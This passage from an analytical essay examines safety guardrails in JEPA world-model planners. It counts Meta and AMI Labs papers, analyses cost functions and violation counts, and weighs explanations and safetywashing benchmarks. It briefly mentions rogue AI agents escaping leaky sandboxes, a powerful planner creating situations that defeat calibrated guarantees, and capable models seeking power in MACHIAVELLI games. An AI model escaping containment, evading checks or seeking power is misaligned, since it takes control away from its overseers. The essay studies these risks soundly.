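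Only some of this carries over to JEPA planners. A language-model agent can ignore or misread a written warning, but a JEPA planner compares predicted costs directly, so a guardrail term always affects the comparison. Rare harms remain a problem, and the wax experiment shows the same weakness in a latent world model. Whether safety constraints reduce task completion depends on the design. JEPA-Shield parked more vehicles with its shield than without it, while SLS² reached the goal with the rope slightly less often than planners with weaker constraints.

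### Who does this work

| Work | Authors' institutions | Where the researchers tested constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Yuceel and colleagues | University of Michigan, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Toyota Motor North America | Simulation |
| Nath and colleagues | Georgia Institute of Technology | Simulation |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon University, Delft University of Technology | Simulation and a real arm |
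| Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy | UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon University | A real arm |
| Zhong and colleagues | Guangdong Bifang Intelligent Control Technology | Simulation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harbin Institute of Technology | Simulated office and household tasks |

None of the six papers lists an author affiliated with Meta or AMI Labs. They are not an exhaustive list, so similar work from either company may exist. LeCun's research contributes indirectly, because he co-wrote LeWM, which JEPA-Shield and SLS² build on, and DINO-WM, which the Skittles experiment used.

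### Limits that someone can specify

In the robot studies, the researchers could say exactly what counted as a violation. The wax must not exceed 72°C, no more than five grains of rice may leave the bottle, and the gripper must stay below 9 cm. In the simulations, a program could label thousands of images. Latent classifiers extend this approach to harms that people can recognise but can't easily express as a formula, though the classifiers still need examples of both safe and harmful outcomes.

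Such methods could plausibly keep hot tea away from a toddler, if the model learned to predict where she would go. But they don't determine whether a robot should wake someone who has asked not to be disturbed if a worried relative calls. People would disagree about how to label that case, and the right answer depends on facts that a camera can't capture. A robot could also pass every collision check and still deceive or bully its owner.

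Calibration doesn't resolve Byrnes's objection either, because the conformal guarantees hold only if new situations resemble those in the calibration set, and a powerful agent could create situations that don't. A larger calibration set wouldn't solve this, because nobody could record those situations in advance.

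## Counting the published work: guardrails against prediction, planning and robot control

The six constraint papers in the previous section came from outside Meta and AMI Labs. That alone doesn't show how the two organisations divide their effort, so this section records the topic of each of their own papers.

The count is this reference's own. It covers papers posted on arXiv from June 2022, when LeCun published his proposal, to November 2026. A paper qualifies if it concerns JEPAs or action-conditioned world models and at least one author lists Meta's laboratory FAIR or Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) as an affiliation. Each paper gets three entries:

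1. its main contribution, which is either representation and prediction, planning, robot control, or guardrails
2. anything in the planning cost besides the distance to a goal or subgoal
3. any experiment that reports how often the system broke a limit

The second and third entries are separate because some papers below write a constraint into their formulas without testing it, and others count violations of constraints that their planners don't include.

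The count started with V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA, followed by the planning papers that H-JEPA cites. The only general search used the terms "joint-embedding predictive architecture world model planning LeCun". The count included no separate searches for Rabbat, Ballas, Balestriero or Fung, or for position papers on the ethics or safety of embodied agents. It is therefore a pilot count, and those searches would be the first step in extending it.

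The rules exclude two important papers. LeWorldModel, by Maes, LeCun and colleagues, lists neither FAIR nor AMI Labs as an affiliation, and LeCun's 2022 proposal is on OpenReview, not arXiv. Including them would add one more planner that minimises only the distance to a goal, and one design for a cost module, presented without experiments.

### Four papers

The count includes H-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, as well as a model for steering mobile robots. *Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which LeCun co-authored, describes this last model. It was trained on video from robots and people, and it predicts what a robot's camera will see after a given movement. The entries for this paper are based on its main text, not its supplement.

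| Paper | Main contribution | Planning cost besides the goal | Violations of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar and colleagues, 2024 | Representation and prediction | Penalties for invalid actions and unsafe states | Reports none, but the planner could not break the limits tested |
| Assran and colleagues, 2025 | Representation and prediction | Nothing | Not reported |
| Mur-Labadia and colleagues, 2026 | Representation and prediction | Nothing | Not reported |
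| *H-JEPA*, 2026 | Planning | In two environments, a term that matches actions between levels | Not reported |
| **Total** | **Guardrails: 0 of 4** | **2 of 4, one of them about safety** | **0 of 4 tested a limit that the planner could break** |

Only one of the six technical sections in the V-JEPA 2 paper reports robot experiments, and most of the others concern learning from video and understanding it, so the paper is not counted under robot control here. It could be, since its robot-arm tests attracted much of the attention, but moving it would not change the guardrail total.

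Four papers are too few to establish what proportion of the published work is about guardrails. Even if they were a random sample, finding no guardrail papers among the four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with such papers making up as much as 53% of the whole. The sample also wasn't random, because two of the papers were the starting points.

### Sixteen candidates still to classify

H-JEPA's reference list contains 16 more papers from the period that concern JEPAs or action-conditioned world models and have LeCun, Rabbat, Ballas or Balestriero among their authors. They are outside the totals, because classifying them would require each paper's affiliations, cost function and experiments:

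- **Planning and control (10):** DINO-WM; PLDM; HWM; *Back to the Features*; *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*; a software library for energy-based JEPAs; *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*; AdaJEPA; LpWM; and a hierarchical controller for simulated humanoids.
- **Representation and prediction (6):** the original image JEPA; the original video JEPA; LeJEPA; Rectified LpJEPA; the 2022 study of slow features; and *Sensorimotor World Models*.

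None of the 16 titles mentions safety, constraints or guardrails. This is weak evidence of what the papers contain, because *Navigation World Models* includes a penalty for unsafe states without mentioning any of these in its title.

Other researchers' summaries add some detail. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes PLDM and DINO-WM as minimising the distance between predicted and goal representations. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving, credits three recent studies, apparently HWM, LpWM and AdaJEPA, with showing the value of hierarchical planning, sparse representations and updating the model while planning. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, summarises what appears to be the study of success in physical planning as showing that JEPAs plan well when they combine action conditioning with prediction in latent space.

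Judging by these summaries, the unclassified papers seem mostly to resemble the classified ones. But a summary of a planning paper would probably leave out a minor constraint experiment, which is the kind of counterexample the search is meant to find.

### A penalty for unsafe states

The navigation model is the best counterexample among the four papers. Bar and colleagues give the planner this cost, which they call an energy:

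energy = − S(s_T, s*) + Σ 1[ a_τ not in A_valid ] + Σ 1[ s_τ not in S_safe ]

S measures how much the final predicted view, s_T, looks like the goal picture, s*. Each sum runs over the steps of the plan, and each bracket adds a large penalty if the action a_τ is not allowed or the state s_τ is not safe. One of their examples is "never explore the edge of the cliff". This rule stays the same wherever the robot is going, so the last term is effectively a guardrail objective, though they don't call it one.

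As printed, however, the safety sum starts at the current state and leaves out the final one, so a plan that went over the cliff on its last step would incur no penalty. This is presumably a slip and would be easy to fix.

A bigger gap is that the main text gives no way for a program to decide whether a predicted state belongs in S_safe. The model can turn its predicted states into pictures, so a designer could train a classifier to recognise a cliff edge in them, but no experiment in the main text does this. In the main planning test, the cost function contains only the similarity to the goal picture, and the results measure how closely the planned path matches a recorded one.

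Bar and colleagues test only constraints on the order of movements. In one test, the robot must go forward for five steps and then turn for three. In another, it must turn for three steps before going forward. The program sets the forbidden part of each action to zero, so the planner never considers a plan that breaks these rules. This guarantees the paper's reported result that "all constraints are met".

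Compared with unconstrained planning, the robot's final position changed by +0.36 when it had to go forward first, by −0.03 when it had to turn first, and by +0.08 under the third rule. The figures are reported as norms of differences, but a norm can't be negative, so they are presumably changes in error. If so, two of the three rules barely affected where the robot ended up.

Setting actions to zero is the right method when the designer can list the prohibited commands. It needs no penalty weight and doesn't depend on any prediction. But it can't keep a robot away from a cliff, because a forward step that is harmless in a car park would take the robot over the edge. The planner needs the untested term to avoid the cliff.

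That term would also inherit the model's weaknesses. In unfamiliar places, the model's predictions gradually start to resemble scenes from its training data, so a cliff edge might turn into an ordinary path. The model also predicts pedestrians' movements poorly. Because its predictions are partly random, the planner scores each plan by averaging three predicted futures. If a plan had a one in ten chance of taking the robot over the edge, and the model represented that chance correctly, there would still be a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of the three futures showed the fall.

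The abstract presents constraints as an advantage over navigation systems whose behaviour is fixed in training, and the introduction gives the example of "no left turns". A user might want that rule for safety or just to follow a preferred route. The formula treats both kinds of rule alike, which is convenient for an engineer but means that a successful test of one kind provides little evidence about the other.

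### Violations that Meta researchers did count

Unlike the four papers in the table, *MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) counts safety violations, which it does during training in simulation. A violation meant exceeding the manufacturer's torque limits or pressing on something with more than 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg object. The method uses a world model that plans in latent space, and with it a real robot arm learned by trial and error to push objects, pick up a juice container and turn a bottle upright in its hand.

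This paper is outside the count because its Meta authors list "Meta AI" rather than FAIR, and because it came from a search by name rather than from the search terms or H-JEPA's references. A targeted search can prove that such work exists, but adding its results to the denominator would distort the proportion. A reader who treats the two Meta labels as equivalent and accepts the search by name would find that one paper in five counts violations the robot could actually commit.

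The earlier version of the system, MoDem, explored too aggressively. On a real robot that had to push a block up a slope, it triggered a safety fault within the first two exploration episodes. Lancaster and colleagues made three changes to it:

1. The planner draws its candidate actions from a policy that starts by imitating ten human demonstrations, and no longer from the full range of possible actions.
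2. Control passes gradually from the imitation policy to the planner as the world model improves.
3. Several networks estimate the long-term value of each plan, and the planner marks a plan down when they disagree.

The third change uses the formula

score = w₁ × (mean of the estimates) + w₂ × (standard deviation of the estimates)

with w₁ positive and w₂ negative. Suppose three networks rate one plan at 8, 8 and 8, and another at 4, 10 and 13. The second plan has the higher mean, 9, but its standard deviation is 3.7. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5, the first plan scores 8 and the second about 7.1, so the robot chooses the plan it understands better.

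In simulation, the new version generally had far fewer violations than the old one while learning at least as efficiently. In the picking task, two of the changes, drawing actions from the policy and using several networks, each led to more violations when added alone. There is no full comparison on the real robot because the old version was too unsafe to run there.

Lancaster and colleagues' planner has no term for torque or force. They say that the policy doesn't observe the violations, so the robot stays within the limits only because it is cautious about unfamiliar actions. They therefore measure how well the robot keeps within the limits, but don't build a guardrail objective. The paper is not a test of LeCun's proposal. I count it mainly under robot control because of its tasks, though this is debatable because much of its contribution is safer learning.

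The researchers also tried a penalty on torque, which is closer to a guardrail. In simulation, it didn't prevent violations serious enough to end training. They explain that the robot has to use too much force before it can learn that doing so is penalized. A fixed cost like the one LeCun proposes would be in place from the start, but the planner would still need a world model that could predict the force of a movement the robot had never tried.

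Hard-coded limits on velocity, acceleration and torque weren't enough either. Every experiment had them, yet the old version kept causing hardware faults. Tight limits can stop a robot from pushing hard enough to do its job, and loose ones let dangerous movements through.

Lancaster and colleagues relate their method to earlier work that estimates a model's uncertainty to make exploration safer. One of their examples is a 2019 paper by Henaff, Canziani and LeCun on driving in dense traffic. The count excludes this paper because it was published three years too early, but it shows that LeCun had worked on a related problem before he published his proposal.

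### Borderline cases

Whether a paper has a guardrail depends on the definition. A reasonable definition is a term or limit that applies whatever the goal is and is meant to prevent a harmful outcome.

The action limits in V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA apply whatever the goal, but they are not counted as guardrails here because their purpose is to keep predictions reliable. Including them would raise the total from none to two, and would also mean counting most software settings that keep a model within its training data. A speed limit set because people work nearby would count as a guardrail, even if the code looked identical.

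**Action matching.** H-JEPA's extra cost term only coordinates its levels, so it counts as something besides the goal but not as a guardrail.

An obstacle cost would count as a guardrail if it penalised contact even when it didn't slow the robot down. A robot that had to go around a sleeping dog would need such a cost. The ant in H-JEPA's maze doesn't need one, because it avoids walls only to reach its goal.

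The uncertainty penalty in MoDem-V2 is the hardest case to classify. It penalizes plans on which the model's networks disagree, whatever the task, and the researchers introduced it partly for safety. But it discourages all unfamiliar plans, including harmless ones, and does nothing about a harmful plan on which the networks agree. It seems best to call it a safety measure but not a guardrail objective, though a reader could reasonably classify it differently.

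H-JEPA compares nine hierarchical methods, including its own, on four properties its researchers consider important: whether they work from images, learn without a task reward, avoid reconstructing images and build a hierarchy of latent spaces. The row for classical control methods includes the 2023 work on safe planning for autonomous systems, but that work gets no credit for its ability to keep within limits because this isn't one of the four properties.

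### The companies

Company posts shouldn't be counted with research papers, so the next table separately covers the public material discussed in the two company sections. "None found" applies only to that material.

| Company | Main public material | Guardrail in a planner | Reported violations of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Home page, launch announcement and job advertisements | Promised but not defined | None found |
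| World Labs | 21 posts and news items, judged by title and summary, with closer attention to the main product posts | None found | None found |
| Runway | Product posts and a study of eight robot controllers | None found | None found; the study measures task success |
| Odyssey | Product announcements and a physics test | None found | None found |
| General Intuition | A world model trained on video games | None found | None found |

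*H-JEPA* appears in the count of papers and not in AMI's row here. The entry for General Intuition rests on the least material.

### What the cases share

In every case, the main published results concern how well a model predicts, generates or reaches a goal. Some researchers do part of the work needed to test guardrails. Bar and colleagues write down a penalty for unsafe states but don't test it, and Lancaster and colleagues count violations but don't give the planner a term for them. A basic guardrail experiment would penalize unsafe states during planning and count the violations. Other researchers have already run experiments of this kind with LeWorldModel.

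The systems differ in where a guardrail could go. V-JEPA 2, H-JEPA and the navigation model all search for a plan that scores low on a cost function, so a designer could add a guardrail as a term in that function. Runway's Praxis-1 produces actions directly and would need a separate check. In World Labs' and Odyssey's products, a person usually steers through a generated scene, so there are usually no machine-chosen actions for a guardrail to restrict.

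The companies also promise different things. AMI Labs says its systems will plan subject to safety guardrails, so the lack of a published definition or test of those guardrails bears directly on its claim. World Labs and Runway mainly promise control over a scene or a useful simulator, and readers can judge those promises without reference to guardrails. The empty cell in the table is therefore a larger gap for AMI than for the others.

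Researchers outside LeCun's circle are also interested in prediction. Zidan and colleagues' survey of world models from many laboratories lists safe deployment in safety-critical domains as one of the field's future directions.

The two papers that come closest to guardrails date from 2023 and 2024, before V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA, but there are too few papers to show a decline in such work. The settings also differed. The robot in the 2023 study learned by trial and error, so its violations interrupted the research, while V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA learned from existing recordings.

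## How to explain the balance of the published work

Readers noticed LeCun's emphasis on prediction soon after he posted the 2022 paper. One reader who summarized it on an AI safety forum pointed out that more than half of the main text concerns the world model. A commenter there thought this work was necessary but found the emphasis worrying, because LeCun doesn't discuss how hard it is to specify what people value, or whether a machine could learn it from them.

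The later papers have about the same balance, and none of the four Meta and AMI papers in the count is mainly about guardrails. At least five explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Planning papers name guardrails as a next step, and experiments start once predictions are good enough | Researchers state in advance how accurate predictions must be, and start when a model gets there |
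| Division of labour | Robot-safety groups add limits to models that LeCun's circle releases | Joint papers, or AMI adopting an outside group's method |
| Unpublished work | Traces such as staff, job advertisements or acknowledgements | Dated internal tests that AMI releases later |
| Ordinary engineering | Limits appear in products and differ by industry | A product's safety file, with its limits and test records |
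| Funds and customers | Safety features in pitches but not in budgets or experiments | Records of safety promises to investors at a time when nobody was working on safety |

All five explanations predict few guardrail papers from Meta and AMI, so the count hardly helps to choose between them. Suppose one explanation gives a 90% chance of finding no guardrail papers among the four, and another gives 80%. A reader who started with even odds between the two would then favor the first by only 9 to 8.

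### Does prediction have to come first?

Guardrails need prediction, and LeCun said in his Brown University talk that acting without it "might be dangerous". A forum reader had made a related point about the 2022 design, that engineers would probably have to train the world model and understand its representations before a cost module could refer to them.

This explains the early years well but 2026 less well. In the main robot tests, V-JEPA 2's planner looked one movement ahead, so a guardrail would have been of little use. But LeWorldModel, which is small and takes little compute to train, came out in March 2026, and by June Nath and colleagues had added working limits to a modified version.

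*H-JEPA* followed in October. Its conclusion proposes testing on a physical robot, learning from video without recorded actions, stating goals in words and letting the upper levels plan in steps of varying length. It doesn't mention guardrails, which would have been natural to include there if they were the next step.

Leaving guardrails until last is also risky, because by then the model may have discarded information they need, as H-JEPA's upper levels did with the moving dot. And since predictions can always improve, the argument could justify postponing guardrails forever unless its supporters say how good predictions must be before work on guardrails starts.

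### Who builds the constraints?

In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim and colleagues adapted a shield for vehicle planners to LeWorldModel. Four of the paper's six authors had already published the vehicle shield. Zhong and colleagues cite 2018 research on shielding and research on control barrier functions, which are formulas for determining which actions keep a system inside a safe region. Robotics researchers have spent years on these tools, so it makes sense for them to add the safety limits while LeCun's colleagues improve the predictions.

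It is less clear that anyone planned this balance. Three of the *JEPA-Shield* authors work for Toyota, whose venture arm has invested in AMI, but that doesn't show an agreement to split the work. *H-JEPA* cites 93 works, but not Nath and colleagues' paper or the earlier studies with the Skittles and the hot wax. Outside researchers also choose their own topics. *WARP-JEPA*, an outside follow-up to *H-JEPA*, made the planner faster and added no safety limits.

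Division of labour also has a practical limit, because outsiders can add constraints only to models they can obtain. AMI has promised guardrails in its own systems, so for an unreleased model it would have to build them itself or bring someone in to do it.

### Work that nobody has published

AMI could be testing guardrails privately, since it has said little about its projects. *H-JEPA*'s acknowledgements mention an obstacle task that the paper does not otherwise report, but this is at most weak evidence of such work.

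AMI would also have to be keeping secrets selectively, because it published H-JEPA's method in detail and linked to the code. It might withhold guardrails if they were the most valuable part of a future product, or if the experiments had failed. But a working guardrail would be excellent publicity for a company that advertises safety. Outsiders can't rule out secret tests, although such tests would give customers and regulators no reason for confidence.

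### Safety as ordinary engineering

LeCun's statements fit this explanation best. He has written on social media that nobody just "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, and that engineers make things reliable through continuous refinement. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction.

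Someone who thinks like this would add limits when building a product, because a reactor needs a maximum pressure and a delivery robot needs a maximum speed. A paper on a general-purpose planner would have no particular reason to include either. AMI has no product yet, so the lack of published limits doesn't count against this explanation.

Ordinary engineering can still take a lot of work. One forum reader expected safety work on LeCun's architecture to resemble work on self-driving cars, where engineers can debug each component separately but need enormous amounts of testing to learn how they behave together. If so, AMI's first products should come with long test records.

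However, this explanation weakens the safety promise. If safety comes from limits that engineers add for each application, they could put many of the same limits around a machine controlled by a language model. "Safe by design" would then give world models little advantage. The explanation also assumes that engineers can foresee the hazards, whereas Byrnes's objection concerns planners capable enough to create situations nobody has tested.

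### Safety language, funds and customers

AMI raised $1.03 billion, the largest seed round in European startup history, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Serena, one of AMI's investors, repeats the company's phrase "an emphasis on safety and reliability" in its profile *AMI Labs*. The phrase is weak evidence of why Serena invested, since investors often copy a company's description of itself. But AMI has a commercial reason to talk about safety, because hospitals and factories care about it.

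The timing counts against this as LeCun's original motive. He wrote about guardrails in 2022 and promoted them in 2023, when he worked at Meta and had no startup to fund. When he presented AMI at the VivaTech conference in June 2026, the benefits that Observer quotes were mainly about intelligence, with systems that anticipate outcomes, plan, reason and perhaps reach human level. He has also dismissed extinction risk in the press, which a founder trying to please safety-minded funders would be unlikely to do.

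Ordinary engineering and division of labour together seem to fit the evidence best. LeCun regards limits as something engineers refine over time, and robotics groups already know how to build some of them. The danger is that product engineers set pressure limits and academics add shields to small public models, while nobody works on guardrails for the general, long-range planner that LeCun ultimately wants.

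### Does "safetywashing" fit?

Critics sometimes accuse AI companies of "safetywashing", a word modelled on "greenwashing". The online essay *Beware safety washing* defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word to mean passing off a technique as safety research when it doesn't improve safety any more than it improves other properties.

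Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They took the results of 26 chat models on general tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and reduced them to one capability score per model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated

capabilities correlation = rank correlation (capability score, safety score)

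across the models for each safety benchmark. A value of 100% means that the most capable model is also the safest, the second most capable is the second safest, and so on. Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to track capability closely. MT-Bench, a common measure of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7%.

Two of their results have a rough parallel in world models. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, had a correlation of 82.2% with capability. For MACHIAVELLI, which uses text adventure games to measure how much harm a model does and how much power it seeks, the correlation was −49.9%. So the more capable models were better at recognising what was wrong but tended to behave worse in the games. The role of a world model is closer to recognising harm, while a guardrail is meant to affect behaviour.

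*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a later audit of safety tests for AI agents, found that the link between capability and misalignment weakened when the comparison included more models. Among models from the same developer, the correlations averaged near zero. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who had built them, which suggests that developers' choices affect safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and reports that tests with the same safety label often rank models differently, while tests of the same capability mostly agree. A correlation with "safety" may therefore depend heavily on the choice of test.

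JEPA planners have no shared set of safety benchmarks, so nobody can repeat the full analysis for them. A crude version is possible with the four planners that Nath and colleagues compared. The rank correlation between reaching the goal and staying within the limit is +0.95 in the cube task and −0.95 in the rope task. Four planners are too few to establish a trend, but a success rate can't replace a safety score.

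V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA present their work as research on prediction and planning, so the term "safetywashing" doesn't fit them. It comes closer to fitting LeCun's claim that JEPA systems would be controllable because they can only accomplish the goals people give them. That claim treats goal-following, which is mostly a capability, as a safety property. Developers do something similar when they use a chatbot's helpfulness score to measure alignment.

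Even so, I would not accuse AMI of safetywashing yet. LeCun has proposed a real mechanism for keeping constraints, and a promise isn't misleading just because it is untested. Ren and colleagues ask developers not to claim improved safety unless safety has improved more than capability. The accusation would be fair if AMI began to cite success rates or better predictions as proof that its systems were safe.

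### A place to put constraints

LeCun's defenders can argue that a planner with an explicit cost function gives engineers a place to put constraints, which is a stronger argument than asking for patience. Engineers can lower a pressure limit from 8 bar to 6 by changing one number, without retraining the world model. They can check a plan's predicted cost before the machine moves. If something goes wrong, they can trace the action back to the prediction or cost term that made it look acceptable.

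A system that outputs actions directly, such as Runway's Praxis-1, has no such place inside it.

The parking tests by Kim and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Besides the planners, they tested two systems that output actions directly. One was GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia robot model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained further for parking. It parked the car every time in scenarios from its training. In new scenarios, it succeeded in 15.6% of runs and was unsafe in 77.1%. The other system, Diffusion Policy, parked the car in 9.4% of new scenarios and never parked the trailer. The complete JEPA-Shield parked the car without a violation in 84.4% of runs.

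This comparison exaggerates the advantage of an explicit cost function, because the direct systems had no safety filter. In the Skittles experiment, a separate filter greatly reduced the spills of a bad controller, and such a filter can check actions from any source. But it needed a world model to predict where each action would lead, so defenders of world models can reply that prediction is useful for safety whichever kind of system chooses the actions.

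Including a constraint in a planner also doesn't ensure that the constraint works. In the trailer test, the LeWorldModel planner with a safety penalty was unsafe in 41.7% of runs. GR00T was unsafe in about 26%, mainly because most of its runs ended harmlessly without parking. Kim and colleagues conclude that useful predictions and reliable checks on constraints are separate requirements, and that a world model can supply the predictions.

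Developers would also lose the advantage whenever they relied on the fast Mode 1 policy in LeCun's 2022 design, which bypasses the cost.

### The dual-use argument

Engineers call a technology dual-use if it serves harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones. Critics can apply the idea to world models in three steps:

1. The planner pursues whatever goal a user gives it.
2. Better predictions help it reach more of those goals, so it becomes more useful to every user.
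3. Its safety improves only if someone specifies limits and tests them.

Better prediction therefore does not by itself make a system safer, and it can increase the harm a malicious or careless user does.

**Pursuing any goal.** One objection is that current planners are far from reaching every goal. H-JEPA, for example, struggles to push a block into place. This objection will weaken as the research succeeds. A more lasting objection is that a company can control which goals its system accepts. A hospital robot might offer only ten tasks. But someone has specified that limit, so this objection is consistent with the argument's conclusion.

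**More capable models may be more useful to every user, including those who want to do harm.** Research on language models offers some support for this. The more capable models that Ren and colleagues tested had more knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with correlations between capability and safety of −81% to −88%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators may judge GPT-5 less safe than the much weaker GPT-2, because GPT-5 can produce harmful material that GPT-2 can't.

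Physical machines are different because a burglar with a better planner still needs a robot. A factory that already owns a hundred robot arms gains far more, and so might a rescue team searching a collapsed building. The overall effect could easily be good. But the argument holds as long as harmful users gain something, and a planner that works for any goal will help them too.

The claim that safety comes only through limits is the most disputed step, because better predictions prevent some accidents without any guardrail. For example, a robot that predicts its grip correctly drops fewer mugs, and delivering them intact is already part of its task. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though these systems could do more harm in malicious hands. A planner that imitates careful operators may also learn limits that nobody wrote down.

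So the third premise is too strong as it stands. It holds for harms that don't interfere with the task, such as carrying tea over a toddler and delivering it successfully. For harms like these, a simple model shows how prediction and guardrails depend on each other:

chance of blocking a harmful plan = p × g

Here p is the chance that the world model predicts the harm, and g is the chance that the guardrail then recognises it and rejects the plan. Without a guardrail, g is 0, so raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 makes no difference. With g at 0.8, the same improvement raises the chance of blocking the plan from 40% to 72%.

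Defenders can fairly say that research on prediction will make future guardrails more effective, though critics can answer that it has no benefit until somebody builds one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, partly supports the critics. It reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general gains in capability would predict.

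Under this formula, improving g blocks more harmful plans when p is high, which is a reason to develop prediction early. But work on g is useful even before p is close to 1. If the world model predicts only half of the relevant harms, a guardrail with g at 0.8 still blocks 40% of the harmful plans that the robot would otherwise have accepted.
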